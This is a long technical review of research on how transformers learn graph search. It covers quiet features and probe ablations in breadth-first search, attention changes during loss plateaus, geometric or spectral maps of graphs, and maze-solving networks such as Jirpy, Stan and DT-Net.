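*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks inside transformers trained on ten standard algorithms. Five of the tasks use graphs: breadth-first search, depth-first search, finding a shortest path, finding a minimum spanning tree (the cheapest set of edges that connects all the nodes) and topological sorting (listing the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge points forward in the list). The main experiments used connected graphs of 11 nodes, with the node names assigned at random. Each network trained on each example at most once, so a jump in performance could not be grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only later learns to generalise.

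In the breadth-first search task, the network reads a start node and a list of edges, and must write all 11 nodes in the order the algorithm visits them. The loss is computed only on this answer. Unlike the path-star task, this task has no goal node and requires a record of the whole search.

Naidu and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on many compute budgets (the total amount of calculation used in training) and kept the one with the lowest loss at each budget. On six of the ten tasks, they found a slow phase, in which more compute hardly helped, and then a fast phase, in which the loss dropped. Breadth-first search was the only graph task among the six, and its loss already declined gradually in the slow phase before falling more steeply.

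The other four graph tasks had no clear transition in this comparison. Naidu and colleagues did find two distinct phases in the graph tasks when they fixed the network's size and increased only the amount of training data, and they found similar transitions within single training runs. The comparison across budgets probably hides these transitions because each point on the curve can come from a network of a different size. If networks of different sizes improve abruptly at different budgets, the lowest loss at each budget can still decline smoothly.

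To see what the networks had learned by each stage, Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes for two quantities that a textbook breadth-first search keeps track of. The adjacency list is the set of neighbours of the node just written. The queue is the set of nodes that the search has found but not yet visited. Take a graph with the edges 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4, and start at node 1:

| Node written | Adjacency list | Queue afterwards |
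|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | empty |

They trained a separate probe for each position and layer on 10,000 puzzles that the network had not seen, and tested the best one for each position on 1,000 more. For comparison, they trained the same probes on a network with random weights.

Probes could read the queue during the slow phase, before the loss fell steeply. Naidu and colleagues call features that appear before the fall "quiet" and those that appear during or after it "loud". They present the adjacency list among the loud features but later name it as an example of a quiet one, so its category is unclear. A textbook algorithm needs the adjacency list to update the queue, so we would expect the list to appear first. But Naidu and colleagues found no strict order, and some features that depend on each other seemed to appear together.

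The order in which probes began to succeed at different positions was also unexpected. On three tasks, including addition and multiplication, probes succeeded first at early positions in the sequence. On breadth-first search, as the compute budget increased, probes could read the queue at late positions first, although within single training runs they generally succeeded at early positions first.

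The choice of graphs may explain this. A typical graph with 11 nodes has about half of the 55 possible edges, so more than nine in ten pairs of nodes are at most two steps apart. After visiting four or five nodes, the search has usually found all the others. From then on, the queue is the set of nodes that the network has not yet written. A probe can read this set from a network that keeps track of its own output, even if the network has learned little about the edges. The probe's results for the late queue may therefore change little because this set is easy to track, and its early appearance is weak evidence that the network is assembling a search. Because most nodes are so close together, these graphs also require much less lookahead than a path-star graph with long arms.

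### Removing the queue

Naidu and colleagues then tested whether the networks used their quiet features. If *x* is the vector at some position, and the probe decides according to the sign of *w* · *x* + *b*, they replaced *x* with

*x** = *x* − ((*w* · *x* + *b*) / |*w*|²) *w*

This is the smallest change that leaves the probe undecided. As a control, they removed a random direction instead.

| Task | Feature | Loss of the intact network | Loss without the feature | Loss without a random direction |
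|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, 11 nodes | Queue | 0.0011 | 0.128 | 0.0046 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.031 | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | below 10⁻⁹ | below 10⁻⁹ | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |

Removing the queue information raised the loss on breadth-first search more than a hundredfold, while removing a random direction raised it about fourfold. The network clearly relied on something that the queue probe had found. The addition results show that a network doesn't always use what a probe can read. Probes could also read the next bit of the first number, but removing it made no difference at 16 bits and a large difference at 32.

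The losses of the intact networks show that all of them had already learned their tasks. The experiment therefore shows what a trained network uses, but not what the queue did during the slow phase or whether its early appearance helped cause the later fall in the loss.

Many quiet features also once again became harder to read at the largest compute budgets, after the loss had fallen. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the best networks may represent the information differently, but did not investigate this. A linear probe can miss information that the network still contains. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes. The features may have changed form, or the networks may have replaced the textbook method with another.

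In the published version of their paper, Naidu and colleagues write that networks learn quiet features before the loss decreases at all, and that these features do not improve the loss by themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier version's results for breadth-first search, where the loss was already declining in the slow phase. Some of the features could have caused that decline.

### Attention that improves during the plateau

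Gopalani and Hu measured hidden progress without a probe. They chose tasks in which they knew exactly where the network should attend, and tracked the share of its attention that fell on those positions.

In the main task, the network reads 16 numbers and writes the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The first output is a copy of the first number, and the network learned this early. Its loss then barely changed between about steps 50 and 150, while the share of attention on the right positions rose noticeably. Over the whole run, this share grew from near zero to almost 0.8, more gradually than accuracy did.

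They also tested whether changing the attention during training affected the plateau. Multiplying the attention to the right positions by ten from the start shortened the plateau, and reducing it to a half or a fifth prolonged it. When they gave a new network the final attention weights from a trained one, it learned the rest without any noticeable plateau. Doing the same with the final embeddings, or with the layer that processes each position separately after attention, did not help, so the slow part of training was learning which positions to attend to.

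Their seven tasks include adding numbers, counting how often each number occurs, and copying or reversing a list, but none is a graph search. The closest is probably one in which a two-layer network has to rearrange a list according to instructions in the input. During its plateau, the network wrote the right numbers in the wrong order. This resembles the stage at which a network can identify the neighbours of the centre of a path-star graph but can't yet choose between them.

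In most of these tasks, including the main one, the right positions are the same in every example, whereas a network that searches a shuffled edge list has to find them in each new puzzle. Baherwani and colleagues saw similar effects in their own artificial tasks, but warn that attention patterns that depend on the input's content may behave differently.

### Gradual assembly or idle parts

These results allow two explanations for a plateau. The network may be gradually building the search mechanism, with each improvement lowering the loss too little to see on a plot. Or it may have already formed some parts of the mechanism, which don't improve its answers until the last part forms.

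The second reading needs an explanation of why training would build the idle parts. Naidu and colleagues suggest that a large network has enough spare capacity to learn them in the background. But spare capacity only makes room for these parts. A part that doesn't lower the loss can develop only by chance or as a by-product of something that does. Such by-products are likely in breadth-first search, because the network has to output 11 nodes, and identifying which nodes remain helps it predict all of them even if it can't yet put them in order.

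There is good evidence that most of a mechanism can be in place before it works. Baherwani and colleagues took a Pythia checkpoint from just before the model learned a task and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the new ability, so the rest of the model could already use the right information once attention supplied it. However, the experiment went back only one checkpoint, and the researchers picked the heads that made the most difference.

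Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how the parts of a mechanism affect each other's growth. Their toy model multiplies three lists of numbers. In the simplest version, with single numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and a target of 1, the loss is

½(1 − *abc*)²

Gradient descent then increases *a* at a rate of (1 − *abc*)*bc*. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as high. When all three are trained together, their small values slow each other's growth, so they take about three times as long to get from 0.1 to 0.2 as from 0.4 to 0.8. By contrast, a number trained alone, with the other two fixed at 1, increases fastest at the start.

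Singh and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in a real network, a two-layer transformer trained on a version of the character-labelling task described earlier in which only the copying strategy works. The network first learned to guess between the two labels shown, stayed on a plateau, and then improved abruptly. They found that three parts had to work together: fetching information from the previous position, matching the characters, and copying the label. When they supplied the correct output of two parts from the start of training, the network learned the remaining part with little or no plateau.

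Singh and colleagues took each checkpoint from ordinary training, replaced every part except the copying part with a perfect version, and measured the loss. Copying seemed to appear abruptly in these measurements, although the network learned it smoothly when the other parts were in place throughout training. The abruptness in ordinary training was therefore real, but it came from how the parts depended on each other.

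The parts of a search may all grow very slowly at first and then speed each other up, rather than growing steadily beneath a flat loss curve, as assumed in the table of lookups. The mechanism would then also change fast when the loss drops. Each small improvement still lowers the loss. In the toy model, the slope disappears completely only if at least two of the three numbers are exactly zero.

I think the evidence favours the view that networks assemble the mechanism gradually, with early parts helping very slightly rather than not at all, but most of this evidence comes from tasks other than graph search. For breadth-first search, Naidu and colleagues removed a feature from networks that had finished training. A more direct test would be to supply a missing part to a network still on its plateau, keep it in place for the rest of training, and see whether the network then learns the other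 parts quickly.

### What a probe cannot show

A network may never use a fact that a probe can read from its activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this in a language model that answered true-or-false questions. It broke the model's activations into simpler features and ranked them by how heavily the probe relied on them and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Interventions on features from both rankings suggested that many features the probe relied on had little effect on the answer.

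The opposite error is also possible. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a network that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, changing the object vectors affected the answer, even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the object vectors, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

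This means that a probe may find the queue in a network on a plateau even if no part of the search is running, or miss the queue even if it is there. When a feature seems to appear also depends on the probe, since a more powerful one may find it earlier. This matters for later work that uses probes to track how networks represent mazes during training.

### Averages and gaps between checkpoints

A score can create an apparent jump, but averaging scores across networks can hide jumps in the individual networks. Suppose ten networks each go from an accuracy of one third to a perfect score within a few hundred training steps, the first after 10,000 steps, the second after 20,000, and so on. Their average accuracy rises in ten increases of less than seven percentage points each, spread over 100,000 steps. Plotting this average as a smooth curve would suggest slow progress, even though each network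 improved suddenly.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of different sizes from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the networks had learned to handle longer numbers. As size increased, average performance improved fairly smoothly because a growing share of networks succeeded, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

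All-or-nothing scoring did not cause the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also measured the largest loss on any digit of each answer, which changes continuously, and still found two groups. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but that such differences between seeds remain. For experiments on graph search, the share of successful seeds and a separate plot of each run are therefore more informative than an average.

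Averaging over different parts of an answer has the same effect. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to produce 16 bits, each of which depended on three bits of the input. The network learned the output bits at different times, and the loss on each one dropped suddenly. If a training set mixes short and long lookaheads, the total loss could hide separate jumps in the same way.

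Widely spaced checkpoints can make a change look slower or faster than it was. If researchers save a network every 100,000 steps and join the points with a line, a jump that took 2,000 steps looks like a slow climb. But if accuracy is at chance at one checkpoint and perfect at the next, they can't tell whether the change took ten steps or nearly the whole interval. The Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so Baherwani and colleagues could date each jump only to within that range. At this spacing, the plateau that Gopalani and Hu studied, and all the progress in attention during it, would have fallen between two checkpoints.

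## Whether a learned map of the graph counts as search

The search mechanisms described so far link edges together. A network can instead give every node a position in some space, so that the positions of two nodes show whether a path joins them. It can then read the answer from this map without following the path.

### Reading a path from coordinates

In a 3 × 3 grid where every edge runs one cell to the right or one cell up, each node can be labelled with its column and row. A path leads from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate has to decrease. Node (3, 2) is reachable from (1, 1), because the differences are 2 and 1, but not from (2, 3), because the row would have to decrease. Subtracting the start's coordinates from the goal's shows whether a path exists, however far apart the nodes are. To write out a path, a network can keep moving to any neighbour that does not overshoot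 the goal in either coordinate.

The method fails when the coordinates don't match the edges. If a wall removes the edge from (3, 1) to (3, 2), the subtraction still gives "reachable" for that pair, although no path is left.

Some graphs have no compact layout. Suppose a graph has ten start nodes, *a*₁ to *a*₁₀, and ten end nodes, *b*₁ to *b*₁₀, and each start node has an edge to every end node except the one with the same number. Since *a*₁ does not lead to *b*₁, at least one coordinate must be lower for *b*₁ than for *a*₁. That coordinate can't also be lower for *b*₂ than for *a*₂, because that would require the impossible chain *b*₁ < *a*₁ ≤ *b*₂ < *a*₂ ≤ *b*₁. Each of the ten pairs therefore needs its own coordinate, so this 20-node graph needs at least ten coordinates.

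### Grids and chains

In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) tested whether transformers learn some graph layouts more easily than others. They trained each four-layer network on a single directed graph. The input was two node names, and the network had to answer whether a path led from the first to the second. The input included no list of edges, so the network had to store the graph in its weights. The test set contained 40 connected pairs at least two steps apart, the same pairs in reverse order, and pairs with no path in either direction. The network trained on all the other pairs.

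On a 10 × 10 grid, the test loss fell and accuracy approached 100%, especially in networks with longer vectors. On ten separate chains of ten nodes, training accuracy also approached 100%, but the test loss kept rising and test accuracy stayed near 80%. Longer vectors increased the test loss on the chains.

Roy and Saparov attribute the difference to the number of dimensions in the layout. A grid needs two coordinates, whereas separate chains, in their view, have no simple layout. In their example, if the chains A→B→C and D→E→F are placed on a single line, either A or D must come first, and the other would wrongly count as reachable from it.

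But two coordinates are enough. We can place A, B and C at (1, 11), (2, 12) and (3, 13), and D, E and F at (11, 1), (12, 2) and (13, 3). Moving between chains then always raises one coordinate and lowers the other. The same method works for any number of chains. Ten chains therefore need no more dimensions than the grid under Roy and Saparov's definition, so dimension alone can't explain the results.

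The number of examples may explain more. The 10 × 10 grid has 2,925 connected pairs, but the ten chains have only 450. With ten chains of five nodes each, test accuracy was near 60%, which is worse than always answering "no". That graph has 60 connected pairs at least two steps apart, and 40 of them are in the test set. When the researchers kept ten chains but increased the total to 200 nodes or more, accuracy came close to 100%, which they attribute to the extra examples.

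The same problem affects their comparison of grids. With 100 nodes, networks did best on a one-dimensional grid, a single chain, and much worse on a five-dimensional one. Longer vectors hardly improved performance, but increasing the grid to 400 nodes did. At 100 nodes, the chain has 4,950 connected pairs and the five-dimensional grid only about 1,400, so the higher-dimensional task also had fewer positive examples. Roy and Saparov inferred the coordinates from accuracy and did not look for them in the networks' vectors.

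The behavioural evidence for a one-dimensional map is more direct. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes transformers that learned a ranking only from neighbouring pairs and could then compare items further apart. The transformers showed the symbolic distance effect, also seen in humans and animals, in which items far apart are easier to compare than close ones. If they had followed the ranking step by step, distant pairs should have been harder.

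### Navigating by the spectrum of a graph

A map stored in the weights fits only one graph. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) found signs that a network can work out a new map for each graph it reads. They trained two-layer transformers on about a million puzzles on connected, undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The input listed the edges in random order, and the network had to write a shortest path between two nodes. It reached 99.42% accuracy on graphs outside its training set. One-layer networks could not learn the task.

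The map seems to contain edges rather than nodes. In a line graph, each edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their original edges share a node. The chain 1–2–3–4 has three edges, so its line graph is a chain of three nodes.

A standard way to lay out a graph uses its Laplacian, the matrix *D* − *A*. Here *A* is the adjacency matrix, and *D* has each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per node, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix. The scaling factor is called the eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues make up the graph's spectrum. When an eigenvector has a small nonzero eigenvalue, its entries change slowly from node to node, so nearby nodes get similar numbers. Cohen and colleagues used a version of the Laplacian that adjusts for the number of neighbours. In the example, its first useful eigenvector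 assigns 1 to edge 1–2, 0 to edge 2–3 and −1 to edge 3–4.

From this they built a path-finding procedure, Spectral Line Navigation. It compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the goal, then moves along the current node's edge that lies closest to a goal edge. For example, on the way from node 2 to node 4, the two edges at node 2 have values 1 and 0, and the only edge at node 4 has value −1. The distances are 2 and 1, so the procedure moves along 2–3, the edge with value 0, and repeats the comparison from node 3.

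Cohen and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that the network does something similar:

- After the first layer, distances between the vectors for edges closely matched distances in the spectral layout. The cosine similarity was between 0.83 and 0.93, depending on the number of attention heads.
- In the second layer, some heads attended to edges at the current node and others to edges at the goal.
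- A ten-node graph can have 45 edges, so they predicted that vectors with fewer than 45 numbers would be too short. Networks with 32 numbers per vector failed and those with 64 succeeded. With 32 numbers, a network could still learn graphs of up to 25 edges but not of up to 35.

Their procedure found a shortest path in 99.32% of the test puzzles, almost the same as the network. But the comparison is biased in the procedure's favor. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and for the others the researchers used more, apparently adding them until the procedure succeeded. That requires checking against the correct answer, which the network doesn't have.

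Cohen and colleagues also averaged the match between the layouts over 100 shuffled versions of each graph, because causal attention hides later edges from earlier ones. The network's layout must be less accurate on any single puzzle. They did not test whether altering the vectors would change the path the network chooses.

During training, the network first learned paths of a single edge, and then accuracy on all the longer paths rose together. A network that learned one additional lookup at a time should have learned the shorter of these paths first, whereas a more accurate layout helps with all of them.

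### Path-star graphs stored in the weights

The contrast between graphs stored in the weights and graphs given in the prompt is sharpest on the path-star task. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained each network on one enormous path-star graph. Some training examples were single edges, shown in both directions. In other examples, the network received the last node of an arm and had to write the path to it from the centre. These paths covered 75% of the arms. For the test arms, the network had seen every edge but never the path.

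A 12-layer transformer did far better than chance on the test arms of graphs with up to about 50,000 nodes, reaching 100% accuracy in the best cases. With 10,000 arms, chance is 1 in 10,000. When the researchers repeated Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment, which puts a new graph in each prompt, a transformer of the same design again did no better than chance.

The network also succeeded when it had to predict only the first node, with no later nodes or shorter arms to learn from and no training paths that overlapped with the test arms. Xu and colleagues' small transformer had failed under similar conditions at *m* = 4, with the graph in the prompt.

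Noroozizadeh and colleagues distinguish two ways to store edges. Write Φ(*u*) for the vector of node *u*. In associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary, and a separate matrix *W* serves as a lookup table. The score for an edge from *u* to *v* is

Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*).

Such a network would still have to chain one lookup for every step along the arm. In geometric memory, the arrangement of the vectors stores the edges, and the score is simply

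Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*),

which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. In the earlier graph with centre 7, nodes 5, 1 and 8 would have similar vectors, and each of the other arms would have a direction of its own. To find the first step toward 8, the network can pick the neighbour of 7 whose vector best matches that of 8. One comparison replaces the whole backward search.

The trained vectors had this structure, with the last node of an arm closer to the first node of the same arm than to the first nodes of other arms. When the researchers froze the vectors at their random starting values, the transformer failed to learn the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence, but it is the best sign here that the network depends on its map.

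The map has limits too. When every node along an arm had two onward branches, the networks still beat chance, but the task was much harder for them if the test paths shared no branches with the training paths. On the large path-star graphs, they also needed the reversed edges in training.

### Causes the experiments rule out

A lookup table would fit the edges just as well, so it is not obvious why a map forms. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several explanations:

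| Possible cause | What they found |
|---|---|
| Later nodes in the path teach the network the first one | It can learn the first node alone, and it learns the nodes of a full path in no particular order |
| Practice at finding paths shapes the vectors | The map also forms when the network trains only on single edges |
| The network has no room for a lookup table | With frozen vectors, the same small networks can still memorise the edges |
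| Weight decay or dropout, two common ways to discourage memorising, force a map | A map can form without either |
| A map is easier to find | On small graphs, a lookup table takes two training steps and a map takes about 100 or more |
| A map is more compact | On path-star graphs and cycles, a lookup table is equally compact or at most twice as large |

These results rule out simple versions of each cause, though the researchers say a subtler measure of complexity might still favour the map. A small network with large starting vectors and a low learning rate learned a pure lookup table, so the starting values and learning rate also matter.

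Results from a simpler network, which has only node vectors and no layers in between, partly explain why networks learn a map of the graph. When this network is trained on single edges, its vectors line up with the slowly varying eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, even when nothing limits their length. This resembles the layout that Cohen and colleagues found for edges. But the simpler network can't store an ordinary lookup table, so it doesn't show why a network that could learn either a table or a map learns the map.

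### Learning only the routes already seen

Storing a graph in the weights doesn't always produce a useful map. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on paths through one fixed directed graph of 100 to 500 nodes, then tested them on new pairs of nodes. A one-layer network scored each candidate for the next node by adding two numbers from its weights. One reflected whether the current node has an edge to the candidate, and the other whether the candidate leads to the goal.

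The record of edges improved steadily, with the gap between the average weight for real edges and for other pairs growing until training converged. The record of reachability stayed incomplete because it linked a node to a goal only if the node had appeared after the start of a training path to that goal.

Suppose the training paths are 1→2→3, 1→6→7 and 3→4→5, and the network has to get from 1 to 5. It has learned that 2 and 6 follow 1, but neither has appeared on a path to 5, so training gives it no basis for choosing 2 over 6. It associates only 4 and 5 with goal 5, and neither is next to 1. The network would have to join the first and third paths to find the route. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on start and goal pairs like this one, even with six layers and six heads.

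Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* that the earlier accuracy was over 90% when the start or one of its neighbours had appeared on a path to the goal. It was about 60% when the nearest such node was two steps from the start.

Wang and colleagues explain this by the training loss, which is lowest when the network reproduces how often each next node followed a given current node and goal. The loss doesn't reward working out combinations that never occurred. Their proof also fixes the node vectors so that no two are similar, which prevents a map from forming in the model it analyzes. But the full transformers in their experiments could adjust their vectors and still had trouble joining paths.

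Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from their separate training on single edges. Training on reversed edges could be another reason, since their networks failed on large graphs without it and Wang and colleagues trained only on forward paths.

Changes to training can fill some gaps in the network's record of the graph. Zhong and colleagues used multi-token prediction. If the network has already learned that *x* has an edge to *y* and that *y* leads to the goal, the loss on the second output can train it to record that *x* leads there too. The method can also make the network learn edges that don't exist. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), Wang, Shen and colleagues let a network generate paths and rewarded the correct ones, so it could learn from routes missing from the original data. With both methods, the network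 can extend its record step by step during training and look up the result later.

### Two answers

Using a learned map can reasonably be called search. Greedy best-first search, a textbook algorithm, always tries the option with the shortest estimated distance to the goal. Spectral Line Navigation works much like this, and it chooses again after every move. John Wentworth's broad definition of search from the 2022 debate would also include Cohen and colleagues' network, because the network accepts many different graphs and returns a plan for each.

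This report's working definition of search requires a network to follow several steps through the graph. The path-star network with a stored map doesn't meet it, because it chooses the correct arm with one comparison. A network that subtracts grid coordinates doesn't meet it either. Both have also learned only one graph, and would need more training if an edge changed. Cohen and colleagues' network is a borderline case, because it has to relate distant edges to each other each time it is given a new graph.

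A network that has learned a map can still need intermediate steps. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) extends the geometric account to questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" and proves that writing out the steps avoids a capacity limit the network would otherwise face.

Maps can develop in small steps that each improve performance. On the 10 × 10 grid, about 30% of ordered pairs are connected. A network that has learned only this percentage has an average loss of 0.61. If it learns the columns but not the rows, it can rule out every pair in which the column would have to decrease, and its loss falls to 0.38. With both coordinates, the loss can fall to zero. Learning one coordinate is therefore useful immediately, whereas the first backward lookup in a path-star graph doesn't help a network choose an arm.

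This early reward can also prevent search from developing. A network that relies on counting edges still makes errors that training can correct, but one with an accurate map makes almost none, so it gains little by learning to follow edges. Walls would bring some errors back, because two cells can be close together on the grid but far apart by any open route. The network could then learn to search around the walls, or it could adjust its map until cells on opposite sides of a wall are far apart.

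## Whether networks trained on mazes show the same pattern

Walls keep a network from relying on a simple map of the grid, but a maze still helps a learner much more than a path-star graph does, because most steps are forced. A 6 × 6 maze without loops has 36 cells and 35 connections, so the average cell has just under two openings, one to enter by and one to leave by. A solver has to choose only at the start and at forks.

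Many wrong turns in a maze also end after a few cells. Suppose a route passes three forks with two exits each, and the wrong branches are one, three and eight cells long. A network that guesses at every fork finds the route one time in eight. If it learns to recognise dead ends one cell long, it succeeds one time in four. With a lookahead of three cells it succeeds half the time, and with eight it always does. Unlike in a path-star graph, each of these increases in lookahead immediately raises the success rate.

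In *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), networks read an image of a 39 × 39 maze and output a route of 100 actions. The training loss covers only the 25 actions that follow the network's unbroken run of correct actions from the start, so the network can learn longer routes gradually. One of the networks, a transformer, got between 34% and 47% of the actions right, depending on the random seed, but at most 1.1% of the complete routes. The per-action figures include correct actions from routes that contain mistakes.

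All this should make search easier to discover in mazes. It also makes high per-step accuracy weaker evidence of search, because a network can get most steps right by following corridors.

### Two maze transformers

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues studied two networks. The smaller one, Hallway, had 1.2 million weights and trained only on mazes without forks. The larger one, Jirpy, had 9.6 million weights and trained on mazes with forks. Both read a shuffled list of the maze's connections, along with a start and a goal, and then wrote the path cell by cell.

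The table gives their percentage scores on new 6 × 6 mazes. For the last three rows, the network received the correct path up to the cell in question.

| | Hallway, no forks | Hallway, forks | Jirpy, no forks | Jirpy, forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 38.3 | 24.2 | 38.7 | 82.4 |
| Path crosses no walls | 54.3 | 37.5 | 53.5 | 84.0 |
| Path ends at the goal | 87.1 | 94.5 | 64.5 | 99.2 |
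| First step from the start | 71.5 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 86.7 |
| Random cell between the ends | 97.3 | 92.2 | 89.8 | 99.2 |
| Last step, onto the goal | 95.7 | 93.4 | 85.9 | 100.0 |

Of the three single steps, the first has the lowest score in every column. In a maze without forks, it is the only step where the network has to choose a direction. The low first-step scores resemble the path-star results, in which networks continued a path easily but couldn't begin it. If Jirpy's scores for whole paths and first steps come from the same mazes, about three quarters of its failures on mazes with forks began with a wrong first step.

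Jirpy still chose correctly in most mazes, unlike the path-star networks under ordinary training. Hallway's 71.5% is harder to interpret because a guessed first step is always right when the start has one opening and right half the time when it has two. Ivanitskiy and colleagues don't report how often each case occurred.

Reaching the goal was a poor measure of success because both networks often wrote an impossible route and then added the goal at the end. On mazes with forks, Hallway's path ended at the goal 94.5% of the time but usually crossed at least one wall.

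Jirpy also did badly on 7 × 7 mazes, after training on mazes that filled at most a 6 × 6 part of the grid. It got 29.3% of whole paths and 60.2% of first steps right. The failure suggests that Jirpy hadn't learned a general search procedure, unless the longer input caused it.

### When the walls become readable

To see whether the networks stored the layout of the maze, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on a single vector, at the marker that opens the path. Each probe predicted whether there was a wall on one side of one cell. Jirpy had the highest probe accuracy of all the networks they trained, above 90%, and its probes worked best at the second of its 12 layers. For comparison, a rule that ignores the network and assumes walls along the whole outer edge and none inside would be right 65% of the time in a full 6 × 6 maze.

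Ivanitskiy and colleagues then trained new probes on checkpoints from throughout training. In Jirpy, the walls became readable mainly when performance rose most sharply. Hallway never developed a clear linear record of the maze. They call Jirpy's sharp rises "grokking-like", meaning that the network rapidly got better at new mazes. They don't report grokking in its original sense.

They describe the match in timing as "suggestive but incomplete" evidence that the record of the maze helps produce the network's behaviour. Some other change, such as better attention to the list of connections, could have improved both the record and the paths. Comparing the two networks doesn't show whether the record helps, because they differed in size, training mazes and loss. Hallway's loss covered the whole text, including the description of the maze, while Jirpy's covered only the path. In a wider set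 of training runs, some networks did well without a record that linear probes could read, although the best ones had one.

The probes also tested for walls, not the route. A record of which cells connect is only one part of a search, so these checkpoints don't show when Jirpy began to choose between branches. The timing also differs from that of the breadth-first search experiment, in which probes could read the queue before the loss fell steeply.

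### Adding a connection inside the network

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such networks use their record of the maze. The researchers trained stronger transformers, with about 19 million weights, on mazes without loops. The two they examined, Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

In both networks, attention heads in the first layer gathered information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon after it in the input. Spies and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In Terry, each connection had a single feature. In Stan, each connection had two, one specific to it and one shared by all connections. This split may explain why earlier attempts to alter such networks with linear probes failed,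 since a probe's direction would have mixed the two features.

Spies and colleagues switched on the feature for a connection missing from the maze, without changing the input text. They counted this as a success if the network then behaved as though the connection existed. Switching features on worked better than switching them off, perhaps because the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence.

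Stan failed when the input listed more connections than its training mazes had contained. But when Spies and colleagues added a connection inside the network instead of in the input, Stan's output reflected it in 35% of cases. So at least some of Stan's trouble with larger mazes came from processing a longer list rather than finding a path. Stan numbered its input positions in a way that doesn't extend to longer inputs, and Jirpy's failure on 7 × 7 mazes may have a similar cause.

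These interventions provide the causal evidence that was missing in 2023, but only for fully trained networks. Nobody has yet altered the record at successive training checkpoints to see when a maze transformer begins to depend on it.

### Filling in dead ends

A recurrent network can use more computation on a larger maze by running the same layers more times. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested two networks that other teams had trained. DT-Net is an ordinary recurrent network, while PI-Net is an implicit network, which repeats its computation until its internal state settles. Each has 0.78 million weights, reads the maze as an image and outputs an image of the path. Both were trained only on 9 × 9 mazes that had no loops and always started at a dead end.

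Both networks performed well on larger mazes of this kind. After 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved every test maze, including all 100 of size 99 × 99. PI-Net's accuracy was nearly perfect up to 59 × 59 and declined on larger mazes. The results on maze size alone would suggest that DT-Net had learned a general algorithm.

When the start could have several openings, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. When the mazes contained loops, both networks' accuracy dropped rapidly, and repeating DT-Net further made no difference.

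DT-Net's failures on loops are a clue to its method. Dead-end filling is a simple way to solve a maze by repeatedly blocking every cell that has only one opening, except the start and the goal, until nothing changes. Suppose the route runs through cells A, B, C and D, and a side passage leads from B to E and then to F. The first round blocks F, the second blocks E, and only the route is left. If F also connects to C, the side passage forms a loop, no cell in it has only one opening, and both ways from B to C remain.

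DT-Net made this mistake. Its output matched that of dead-end filling, including the errors, on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. Unlike dead-end filling, however, DT-Net has difficulty when the start has several openings. Knutson and colleagues conclude that it learned the algorithm only approximately.

Dead-end filling never compares two routes. It is well suited to learning in small steps, because each cell that the network correctly blocks makes the output more accurate, even if the rest of the maze is unsolved. DT-Net's training also rewarded partial progress, because the network often had to continue from an unfinished state that it had produced itself. Knutson and colleagues examined only finished networks, so their work doesn't show whether the skill developed gradually.

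Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with loops. Even a very small number of loops greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. But the networks became worse at solving larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match their output to any known algorithm. The narrower training set, without loops, had produced a recognisable algorithm, but it was wrong for mazes with loops. Ye and colleagues had also found that restricting the training graphs favoured an algorithm, but that algorithm was correct for every graph within the network's capacity.

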